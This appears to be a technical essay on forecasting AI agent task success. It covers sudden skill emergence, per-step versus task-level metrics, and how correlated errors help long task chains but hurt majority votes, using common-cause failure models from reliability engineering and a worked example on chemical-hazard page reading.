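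Michaud and colleagues built a toy problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network takes 100 bits as input and must output whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Extra bits indicate the subtask, and some subtasks come up much more often than others. Each subtask had a rough threshold for training data, and another for network size, below which the networks failed and above which they succeeded. The loss averaged over all 500 subtasks still fell smoothly.

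Real language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of text for several Pythia models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most, it fell at several sizes, and the researchers suggest this is because several skills contribute to the same prediction. They selected the sharpest curves they show as extreme cases, so those curves can't be used to estimate how common sudden learning is.

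The Pythia measurements also help assess the mirage argument. Mean loss fell as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters and α was 0.083. If the loss on every token in an answer fell at that rate, then by Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% would require about 10¹⁶ times as many parameters, whatever the answer's length. For accuracy to rise that much over the 500-fold range of model sizes Schaeffer and colleagues tested, α would have to be about 0.5, six times as large. Some of the gap arises because ordinary text contains tokens that nobody could predict, which slows the fall in mean loss. But if accuracy on a task does rise that much within one model family, the loss on the task's own tokens must be falling quickly, and the answer's length can't explain why the rise is so fast.

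A simple mechanism could make a skill appear abruptly during training. *Position* (2025) discusses simplified networks in which the strength of a skill is a product of weights in successive layers. While both weights are small, each slows the other's growth. Once they have grown a little, the skill's strength rises quickly, then levels off near its target, so progress during training follows an S-shaped curve. This explains sudden learning within one training run better than it explains differences between small and large models. For model size, the explanation relies on the assumption that a model of a given size has access only to a fixed number of the most frequent skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

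Whether a skill seems to appear suddenly can depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many models of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the results fell into a good cluster and a poor one. A developer who trains only one model of each size can see smooth improvement if the models all fall in the same cluster, but will see a jump if the results move from the poor cluster to the good one as size increases. If larger models land in the good cluster more often, the average over seeds rises gradually, even if hardly any single model scores near that average.

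In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that need several skills at once. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on 5,000 pictures of circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. A training set could include as few as four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. The models were then tested on combinations they had never seen, such as a small blue triangle. They learned the combinations furthest from the training set last, and their success on unseen combinations rose suddenly. Okawa and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to the way success rates for shape, colour and size multiply, since a picture is right only if all three are.

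Multiplication can explain only part of that rise. Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities from three classifiers, one for each property, so some of the effect comes from the measure itself. By the slope formula above, the product of three equal logistic curves is at most 24% steeper at 50% than any one of them. If the rise was much sharper than that, at least one of the three skills must itself have improved quickly. Okawa and colleagues present the experiment as a source of hypotheses and warn against applying its results directly to large models.

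### Why benchmark averages rise smoothly

Benchmarks average over many tasks, which hides jumps in individual tasks. Suppose every task in a benchmark has one bottleneck step, and the difficulties of these steps are spread evenly over a range of width W. In the middle of that range, the average success rate rises with a slope of about 1/W, and the steepness of the individual steps has almost no effect. If W is 20/a, the benchmark's slope is 0.05a, a fifth of the slope for each task. The benchmark would rise at the same rate even if success on each bottleneck step jumped straight from 0 to 1.

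A smooth benchmark curve is therefore not evidence that individual abilities arrive gradually, and users can't predict from it when a particular task will start to work. The benchmark score would jump only if many of its tasks had bottlenecks at about the same level of ability. This could happen if they all depended on one skill, such as giving answers in a format that the grading program accepts.

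### Forecasting from per-step averages

Forecasters sometimes try to predict task success from a measure that improves more smoothly, such as average accuracy per step. This works if all steps improve together, but otherwise the average can rise a lot with no visible change in task success. The table shows three hypothetical models on a ten-step task with one hard step.

| Model | Nine ordinary steps | Hard step | Average step | Prediction from the average | Task success |
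|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 63.1% | 1% | 0.04% |
| B | 95% | 1% | 85.6% | 21% | 0.6% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 94.5% | 57% | 57% |

Between models A and B, the average improves by 22.5 points, but the task remains practically impossible. Between B and C, the average improves by only 8.9 points, while task success rises from 0.6% to 57%. A forecaster who relied on the average would overestimate model B's task success and then be surprised by the size of the jump to model C.

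Task success can also rise while average step accuracy falls. Suppose a model always gets the nine ordinary steps right and gets the hard one right 5% of the time. Its successor gets each ordinary step right 95% of the time and the hard one 45% of the time. Average step accuracy drops from 90.5% to 90%, but task success rises from 5% to 28%. Models that are better overall are indeed worse at some skills. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 but did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

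Something similar can happen inside a network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learned useful internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Measuring those features would have revealed progress that the scores did not show, though predicting when the scores would rise is harder.

A better measure is H, the sum of −ln p over the steps, which determines the task's success rate. It falls from 7.8 for model A to 5.1 for model B and 0.6 for model C. The hard step accounts for 4.6 of model B's 5.1. For a text answer, −ln p is the loss on each token, so the chance that a model writes the correct answer word for word is exp(−total loss). This holds even when errors are not independent, provided each token's loss is calculated given the correct earlier tokens and the model samples from its unaltered probabilities.

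The total loss also has limits as a forecasting tool. If the loss on one key token falls abruptly, so does the total. Most agent tasks also have many acceptable solutions, so there is no single correct text to score. An evaluator can instead test the hard step separately, after completing the earlier steps for the model. But this takes many attempts when success is rare. In 50 tries at a step with a 1% success rate, there is a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

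### Uneven ability in 2026

The models of 2026 handle some kinds of steps much better than others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such models jagged, meaning they perform at expert level on many hard tasks and fail at some that most people find simple. The paper proposes that developers measure and report the whole profile of a model's abilities.

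Vision is the clearest weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. Each question was meant to test a single ability, so the results apply to individual steps, not long tasks. The team built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, so the 73% depends on that selection and the share could be quite different in ordinary work.

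Perception can be the bottleneck in a multi-step task even when the task seems to test something else. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of failures, while problems interacting with it caused only 7.4%. Even in puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, 35 of 63 failures came from misreading the scene. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Perception errors made up 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures, so most of GPT-6 Astra's advantage came from better perception.

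*Lost in Perception* (2026) tested what would happen if models could see better, which counting the causes of failures doesn't show. It replaced what models had misread in physics and geometry diagrams with accurate descriptions. The models then solved many of the problems they had failed, but not all, which means that some problems have a second bottleneck in reasoning. On those, better vision will raise success only until reasoning becomes the limit. The study covered five models and none of the leading closed ones, so newer models may have less trouble with the reasoning.

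The steps of AI research are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how well coding agents do the company's own research tasks. Its figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A project that needs one task of each kind would succeed at most 25% of the time, even if agents became perfect at monitoring. The figures don't show why serving code is harder. Those tasks may contain one very difficult step, or they may be longer.

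The odds of success are 11 times as high for monitoring as for serving code. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains multiplied the odds by 2.9 and 3.6, so the gap between monitoring and serving code equals about two such periods of progress.

In both groups of tasks, −ln P fell by nearly half, as the product rule predicts if the error rate at every step halves. But these are averages over many different tasks, and would look much the same if agents had abruptly overcome one bottleneck after another. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in P may not come entirely from better models.

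## Do correlated errors raise or lower the chance of finishing a task?

Correlated errors raise the chance of finishing a task if every step must succeed and the error rate per step stays the same. When errors cluster in some runs, more runs are free of errors.

### When all steps fail together

Suppose each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability p, but the steps always fail together, perhaps because the agent has misread the instructions. A run then has either no errors or n errors, so the task succeeds with probability p, instead of pⁿ as it would if errors were independent. At 95% per step, the agent finishes 95% of tasks whether they have 20 steps or 100. With independent errors, it would finish 36% of 20-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks.

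Correlation between errors doesn't change their average number. A 20-step run with a 95% chance of success at each step has one error on average. Independent errors are spread across many runs, so 64% of runs have at least one. If all the steps in a run succeed or fail together, 5% of runs have 20 errors each and the rest have none.

Dependence can also lower success. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a two-step task that depends on a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. Each step has a 50% success rate in both cases, and the product rule gives 25%. For any two steps with correlation ρ between their outcomes,

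P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ could be negative if steps share a fixed budget, so that an agent that uses a lot of it on one step has too little left for another.

None of this means that shared causes of failure are good for an agent. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, and then acquires a new flaw: in 10% of runs it misreads the instructions and fails every step. Its task success drops from 36% to 32%. Its success rate per step drops from 95% to 85.5%, which the product rule would turn into a task success rate of 4%. The flaw does harm, but far less than the same number of independent errors would. (About 69% of each step's failures now come from the shared cause, a share that engineers call the beta factor.)

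### When the success rate varies between runs

Many shared causes don't ruin every step, but make a whole run somewhat better or worse. To model this, let p vary from run to run with mean μ, and let errors be independent within each run. The chance of finishing n steps is then E[pⁿ], now averaged over runs, and the same bound holds as when p varies between tasks:

E[pⁿ] ≥ μⁿ

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the proof uses the fact that the graph of xⁿ curves upwards, so it never goes below its tangent. For the tangent at μ, this means that

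pⁿ ≥ μⁿ + nμⁿ⁻¹(p − μ)

for every p between 0 and 1. Averaging over runs removes the last term, because p − μ averages to zero. For two or more steps, the two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal only if p is the same in every run.

The result also holds for steps of unequal difficulty if we can rank runs from worst to best so that no step gets harder as the ranking rises. If conditions that make one step easier make another harder, correlated errors can either raise or lower the chance of finishing.

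The same inequality applies when several runs must all succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts, and in all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If every task had a 61% success rate, it would succeed in all eight only 2% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the model succeeds almost every time at some tasks and less often at others.

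### A worked example

How much clustering helps depends on how p varies. The beta distribution is a convenient choice for a quantity between 0 and 1. In the version called Beta(19,1), the density at p is 19p¹⁸ and the mean is 19/20, or 95%. Half of all runs have a p above 96.4%, while 14% have a p below 90%. The success rate for n steps is

E[pⁿ] = ∫₀¹ pⁿ × 19p¹⁸ dp = 19/(19 + n)

The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in step outcomes that lies between runs rather than within them, is 1/21, or about 0.05. This is also the correlation between any two steps in the same run.

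| Steps in task | Independent errors | p varies as Beta(19,1) | All steps fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 65.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 48.7% | 95% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 27.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 16.0% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 8.7% | 95% |

Such a small correlation is almost invisible in a two-step task, but it makes success 27 times as likely in a 100-step task.

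In the Beta(19,1) column, doubling the length of a long task roughly halves its success rate instead of squaring it, because 19/(19 + n) is close to 19/n when n is large. Success falls as a power law rather than exponentially because only runs with low error rates are likely to finish a long task. A run with error rate e gets through n steps with probability of about exp(−ne), so it has a reasonable chance only if e is around 1/n or less. The share of runs with an error rate that low is about 19/n, so the success rate also falls in proportion to 1/n. For a general Beta(a,b), success eventually falls as n^(−b).

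The power law depends on some runs having error rates very close to zero. If no run had a p above 99%, the overall success rate could not exceed 0.99ⁿ. If 5% of runs never failed, the success rate would level off at 5% as tasks got longer.

The worse runs tend to fail early, so the hazard rate falls as these tasks go on, as it does when easy and hard tasks are pooled. After k steps without an error, the chance of failing at the next step is 1/(20 + k), which starts at 5% and falls to 2.5% after 20 clean steps and 0.8% after 100. Statisticians call such a hidden difference between runs frailty.

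The gap also depends on how an analyst measures the error rate. The 5% is an average over all steps, including those that come after an error. If every run of a 20-step task stops at its first error, the analyst will find about 3.7 errors per 100 steps attempted, because good runs contribute more steps. The product rule then gives a 47% chance of finishing, close to the true 49%. But for a 100-step task, the same rate gives 2%, far below the true 16%.

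The formula 19/(19 + n) is Hilton's hardest-step formula, m/(m + n), with m = 19. The largest of 19 random numbers between 0 and 1 follows Beta(19,1). If that number is p, each step's random difficulty falls below it with probability p.

Clustering also changes how success rises with ability, helping weak models much more than strong ones. Suppose a better model reduces −ln p by the same factor in every run, which keeps p in the Beta(a,1) family. With independent errors, success on a 100-step task reaches 10% when the average error rate per step is 2.3%, and 90% when it is 0.105%. With clustered errors, the rates are 8.3% and 0.111%. If error rates halve every 3.6 months, going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 months with clustered errors instead of 16, because models reach 10% sooner. Clustering makes little difference at 90% because most failed runs contain only one error.

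Lin and colleagues found this kind of clustering in a real agent. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B through 512 episodes of ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of getting them all right, but the agent actually did so in 62% of episodes. For 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Some of the clustering arose because some games were harder than others. The correlation between success at a step and having made no earlier errors was 0.079 across all games, but only 0.035 among repeats of the same game.

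### Why the same correlation harms backups

Reliability engineers proved a more general version of this result in the 1960s. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, studied machines whose components don't fail independently. They called a set of random variables associated if any two functions of them that never decrease as the variables increase have a covariance of at least zero. Let Xᵢ be 1 if step i succeeds and 0 if it fails. X₁ and the product X₂X₃…Xₙ are both functions of this kind, so

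E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] ≥ E[X₁] × E[X₂…Xₙ]

Repeating the argument for the remaining steps gives the first line below. Swapping success and failure gives the second.

P(all steps succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(all steps fail) ≥ (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Steps with a shared p that varies between runs are a special case. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) develops the theory further.

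The first inequality means that correlated errors help a chain, which fails if any step does, and the second means that they hurt a redundant system, which fails only if all its parts do. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) calls this pair of results the "dependence duality". Its example has two steps that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298, the average measured in a system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. The correlation lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75% under independence to 8.33%, a fall of 15%. It raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, 6.7 times as high.

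With the Beta(19,1) distribution, a 20-step chain succeeds 49% of the time, compared with 36% if errors were independent. But if an agent has three ways to do a single step and needs only one to work, all three fail 0.065% of the time instead of 0.0125%, about five times as often. Hidden differences between runs therefore make long chains more likely to finish and make retries within a run less useful.

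### Why correlations between pairs of steps are not enough

Association is stricter than positive correlation between every pair of steps. Esary and colleagues showed that the two conditions are equivalent for two steps, but they differ for three or more. Li proves this with two cases in which every step fails half the time and every pair of steps fails together 27% of the time, a correlation of 0.08.

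| Failed steps out of three | Case A | Case B | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 4% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 69% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 27% | 12.5% |

The task succeeds 27% of the time in case A and 4% in case B, although each step has the same chance of failing in both cases, and so does each pair of steps. The chance that at least one step fails is the sum of the three single-step failure rates, minus the sum of the chances that both steps in each pair fail, plus the chance that all three fail. Pairwise data don't determine that last term. Li derives the exact range of success rates consistent with the pairwise data, and cases A and B are the two ends of that range for these figures.

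The range can be wide for longer tasks. Suppose 20 steps each succeed 95% of the time, and every pair has the same correlation as in the Beta(19,1) example. Task success can then be anywhere from 9% to 63%. At the low end, 90% of runs have exactly one error and about 0.5% fail at every step. At the high end, 37% of runs have two or three errors and the rest have none. Estimating task success therefore requires data on how often runs have no errors, which pairwise correlations don't provide.

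### A derivation with the wrong sign

Khanal and colleagues make the opposite claim in *Beyond pass@1*, that positive correlation makes success fall faster than exponentially. The derivation in their appendix starts with T steps that each fail with probability ε, and a covariance of ρε² between any two failures. The number of failed steps then has variance

Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε²

This is correct. From it, they conclude that

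P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

The second formula does not follow from the first. If the average number of errors stays the same, a larger variance puts more runs far from the average, and since no run can have fewer than zero errors, this often means more runs with none. The chance of no failures is 1, minus the sum of the failure rates, plus the sum of the pairwise overlaps, followed by higher-order terms. Positive correlation increases the overlaps, so when ε is small and the higher-order terms are negligible, the correlation term in the exponent should have a plus sign.

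The case in which all steps fail together shows where the derivation goes wrong. Let ε be 5% and T be 20. The covariance between any two failures is then 0.0475, so ρ is 19. It can exceed 1 because it is the covariance divided by ε², not an ordinary correlation. The variance formula gives 19, which is correct for runs that have either 0 or 20 errors. But the formula for success gives an upper limit of 0.004%, when the true success rate is 95%. Even with two steps, the formula gives a limit of 86%, still below the true rate of 95%.

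The mistake affects the paper's advice. Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize lowering the correlation between errors over lowering the error rate alone. But at the same error rate, spreading the errors more evenly over runs would usually make long tasks less likely to succeed. Khanal and colleagues support their claim by pointing out that success fell faster than geometrically between their short and long tasks. These were different tasks, though, and harder steps in the longer ones could also explain the drop.

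### What can make success fall faster than exponentially

If λₖ is the hazard rate at step k, the chance of completing n steps without an error is always

(1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

Success can fall faster than exponentially only if the hazard rate rises as an error-free run continues. For example, later steps might be harder, or a long record of correct work might distract the agent from its instructions. In Li's case B, the hazard rate is 50% at the first step, 46% at the second and 85% at the third, which is why success is so low despite the positive correlations.

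A rising hazard can be hard to notice in short tasks. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% at the first step and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The agent completes 81% of 20-step tasks. A constant hazard with the same 20-step success rate would give 35% success at 100 steps, but the rising hazard gives 0.5%.

If any error fails the task, contagion, in which one error makes later errors more likely, cannot change the success rate. That rate depends only on how likely each step is to succeed when all earlier steps have succeeded. For example, an agent that fails 5% of steps until its first error and 50% of steps after that still completes 36% of 20-step tasks, the same as without contagion. However, contagion can make the product rule far too pessimistic, because it lowers the average success rate per step. In this example, the average drops to 79%, and applying the product rule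 to it gives a task success rate of 0.9%.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the rapid decline they saw to agents that persist in an error once they have made it. This persistence cannot push the success rate below the chance of an error-free run, because it starts only after an error. If some runs with errors still succeed, persistence affects how many do, but those successes are added to the error-free ones.

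The argument also depends on what counts as an error. Under one convention that Lin and colleagues describe, as in LeCun's tree, only fatal errors count, meaning those that make the task impossible to complete. Smaller slips can still make a later fatal error more likely, as when an agent misnames a variable and then builds on the wrong name. If one slip leads to others, an analyst who records only fatal errors would see the risk of a fatal error at each step rise in runs that appear error-free.

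## How do engineers model failures with a shared cause?

Engineers split each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those it shares with other components. They developed this method for redundant equipment, such as the spare pumps and valves of a nuclear plant, where shared causes do the most harm. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one, and each fails to start 1% of the time. Both pumps fail about once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent, but about 11 times in 10,000 if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both.

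Since the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, analysts have seen shared causes as a dominant reason that redundant systems fail (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013, *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*).

### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason for a failure, and correcting it would prevent similar failures. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to the same root cause, such as a common design, location, software or maintenance crew. If a technician follows a faulty procedure and miscalibrates two pressure sensors, the procedure is the root cause and the shared maintenance is the coupling factor.

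A plant can therefore correct the procedure or have different crews calibrate the two sensors. Correcting the procedure makes each sensor more reliable. Using separate crews may not, but it makes both sensors less likely to fail at once.

Engineers usually treat cascades separately. In a cascade, one component's failure brings down the next, whereas a shared cause acts on each component directly.

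### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. (It has nothing to do with the β in METR's curve or with the beta distribution.) If a component's total failure rate is λ, then

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

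where the first term covers independent failures and the second covers shared ones.

For a single demand or a single run, probabilities are more convenient than rates. Let q be a component's overall chance of failing. The shared cause then strikes with probability βq and disables every component. When it doesn't strike, each component fails independently with probability

r = (q − βq) / (1 − βq)

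The denominator keeps each component's overall chance of failing at q.

The model appeals to engineers largely because it needs only q and β. They get β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the checklist's 37 questions are ambiguous and that its scores look arbitrary.

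The model's main weakness is its assumption that a shared cause always disables every component, so it can't represent a cause that disables only two of three sensors. It also gives shared causes the same weight whether a system needs one working sensor or two.

### The alpha-factor model

The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures by counting how many components each failure event involves. In a group of m components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of them fail. The chance that a particular set of k components fails together, and no others do, is

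qₖ = q × kαₖ / [C(m − 1, k − 1) × (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula assumes that components are interchangeable, so that every pair is equally likely to fail together.

A beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that are shared, while an alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that involve a given number of components. With three components and a beta factor of 0.5, half of each component's failures are shared, but only a quarter of failure events are triple failures (α₃ = 25%), because a triple failure counts as one event even though it appears in the records of all three components.

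Estimating the alpha factors requires records of joint failures, which are rare. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a system of four components with 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of these events, and two failed together in the remaining one. Used alone, these counts imply that three or four components never fail together. Analysts avoid this conclusion by combining the counts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed before seeing the data. The results depend heavily on the prior. The estimated share of events that disable all four components is 0.1% with a prior based on expert expectations and 2.5% with a prior that treats all four outcomes alike.

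Alpha factors also lump all causes together, so researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have calculated separate factors for different kinds of cause. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that, for pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of all failure events disable both pumps, compared with 3.5% of events with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

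### Shock models

W. E. Vesely's binomial failure rate model, from 1977, describes the shared cause itself. Shocks arrive at random at a rate ν, and each shock disables each component independently with probability p. If λᵢ is a component's rate of independent failure, its total failure rate is

λ = λᵢ + pν

The number of components that a shock disables follows a binomial distribution. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, each shock has a 20% chance of disabling each of three components. All three then fail in 0.8% of shocks, and at least two fail in 10.4%. A beta-factor model with the same rate of shared failures per component would assume that every shared failure disables all three. It would overstate the effect of shared causes by a factor of 25 if the system needs one working component, and by a factor of about two if it needs two.

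To estimate ν, engineers must also record shocks that disable nothing, which often leave no trace. The model also treats all shocks as equally strong. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) places this model within a broader family of common-shock models developed by Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin. The family also includes lethal shocks, which disable every component at once, as in the beta-factor model.

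### From pumps to AI runs

When a single agent works through a task, each step counts as a component. When several agents answer the same question and a program takes the majority answer, each agent's answer counts as a component. The formulas apply to both cases.

Several plausible causes could make many steps of a run fail.

| Shared cause | What couples the steps | Steps at risk |
|---|---|---|
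| A misread goal | The plan they all follow | Nearly all |
| A missing tool permission | The tool or account | Those that need the tool |
| A false belief held in context | The text the model rereads at every step | Those that depend on the belief, once it has formed |
| A flaw in the surrounding software | The program that carries out the model's commands | Those that use the faulty part |

Only the misread goal comes close to the all-or-nothing shock of the beta-factor model. Failures that follow from a false belief may have a shared cause or form a cascade, depending on where the belief came from. If the agent read it in an out-of-date manual, the manual is a shared cause, but if the agent invented it at step three, the later failures are consequences of that error.

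Separate agents can also fail from a shared cause. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that agents built from the same base model and prompt often make the same systematic errors. Using different models doesn't remove every coupling factor. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) lists causes outside the models, such as a corrupted search index or a tool that all the agents use. If every agent reads the same false document, they may agree on the same wrong answer.

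### One beta factor in a chain and in a vote

Suppose each component fails 5% of the time and the beta factor is 0.5. That beta factor is far above the checklist values for hardware but may be realistic for AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a value of about 0.46 from results for nine AI judges.

The shared cause strikes in 2.5% of runs. In the others, each component fails with probability r = 0.025 / 0.975, or about 2.56%. A 20-step chain therefore succeeds with probability

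0.975 × (1 − 0.0256)²⁰ = 58%

With independent errors it would succeed 36% of the time. A two-out-of-three vote gives a wrong result if the shared cause strikes, or if at least two of the three voters fail independently. (This assumes that voters who are wrong agree on the same wrong answer.) Its chance of failure is

0.025 + 0.975 × (3r²(1 − r) + r³) = 2.7%

If the errors were independent, the vote would have a 0.7% chance of failing. The shared cause makes the chain more likely to succeed and the vote almost four times as likely to fail, as the theorem of Esary and colleagues implies.

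The shared cause accounts for most of the vote's failures but few of the chain's. Removing only the shared cause would cut the vote's failure rate from 2.7% to 0.2% but raise the chain's success rate only from 58% to 59%. Eliminating only the independent errors would raise the chain's success rate to 97.5%, but the vote would still fail 2.5% of the time.

Under the beta-factor model, the success rate falls almost exponentially as a chain gets longer. The hazard rate is 5% at the first step and 2.56% at every later step, because an agent that passes the first step has escaped the shared cause. The success rate then halves about every 27 steps, instead of every 14 with independent errors. At 100 steps it is 7%, compared with 0.6% for independent errors and 16% for runs whose per-step success rates follow the Beta(19,1) distribution. The beta-factor model gives a lower success rate than Beta(19,1)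 even though its correlation between steps is ten times as high (0.49 instead of 0.05). This is because a rare catastrophe that hits every step produces a high correlation but leaves the other 97.5% of runs with nearly equal chances of success.

A weaker but more frequent shock changes both results. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a vote in which a shared failure changes every voter's error rate without making them all wrong. For instance, if a shock strikes 10% of runs and raises each component's error rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, the average error rate is still 5%.

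| | 20-step chain succeeds | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 36% | 0.7% |
| Beta factor of 0.5 | 58% | 2.7% |
| Weaker shocks in 10% of runs | 54% | 2.0% |

A shock that leaves most steps unharmed still causes nearly every 20-step chain it hits to fail, because a chain fails if any one step does. The all-or-nothing assumption is therefore optimistic for chains, although it is cautious for votes, and engineers usually want caution.

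The strength of a shock matters even more with many voters. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), as voters are added, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example with weaker shocks, each voter's chance of being wrong never exceeds 27.5%, so adding enough voters would eliminate nearly all failures. Under the beta-factor model, the failure rate could never drop below 2.5%.

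### Three models reading chemical-hazard pages

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied a beta factor to a real AI system that read a web page from the European Chemicals Agency and returned the codes of all the hazard statements listed for a substance. Three models read images of the same saved page: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can run locally. A program kept each code that a majority of the models reported. An answer was correct only if its set of codes matched the official record exactly.

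The team ran each model ten times on each of nine substances and excluded three calls that failed for technical reasons. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The results for the other seven were very uneven.

| System | Failures on substances with several hazard statements |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
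| Majority vote | 1 of 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. It failed once, on acetone, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and Qwen left out a code. With two answers remaining, the program required both to agree, so Qwen's omission made the vote fail.

Tunctürk and colleagues also estimated the vote's reliability from the models' separate results. Their calculation allows the voting program itself to fail, with probability v. If Φ is the chance that at least two models fail, the chance that the system fails is

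v + (1 − v)Φ

Every answer must pass through the voter, so adding models can't bring the system's failure rate below v. To calculate Φ, the team assumed that a fraction γ of the best model's failures had a cause shared by all three models. They used the best model because a cause that makes all three fail can't occur more often than the best one fails.

They varied both quantities and gave each result as a range, because the estimates depend on the choice of prior. These figures are based on the assumption that 80% of substances have several hazard statements.

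| Share of the best model's failures with a shared cause (γ) | Voter never fails | Voter fails 1% of the time | Voter fails 5% | Voter fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5–6.1% | 4.4–7.1% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.5–6.5% | 4.5–7.5% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 1 | 3.5–7.1% | 4.5–8.1% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

The estimated failure rate is 0.05–3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone and 8.2–12.6% for Gemini alone. A voter that failed 5% of the time would therefore remove most of the vote's advantage over Gemini. Even with a perfect voter, using GPT-5-mini alone is probably better, on these estimates.

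The shared cause has little effect in this table largely because of how the beta-factor model defines it. GPT-5-mini never failed in the tests, so any fraction of its failures is small. The main threat to the vote is that Gemini and Qwen fail on the same page, perhaps because both misread a certain layout. This beta-factor model cannot represent a cause that affects those two but not GPT-5-mini, whatever the value of γ.

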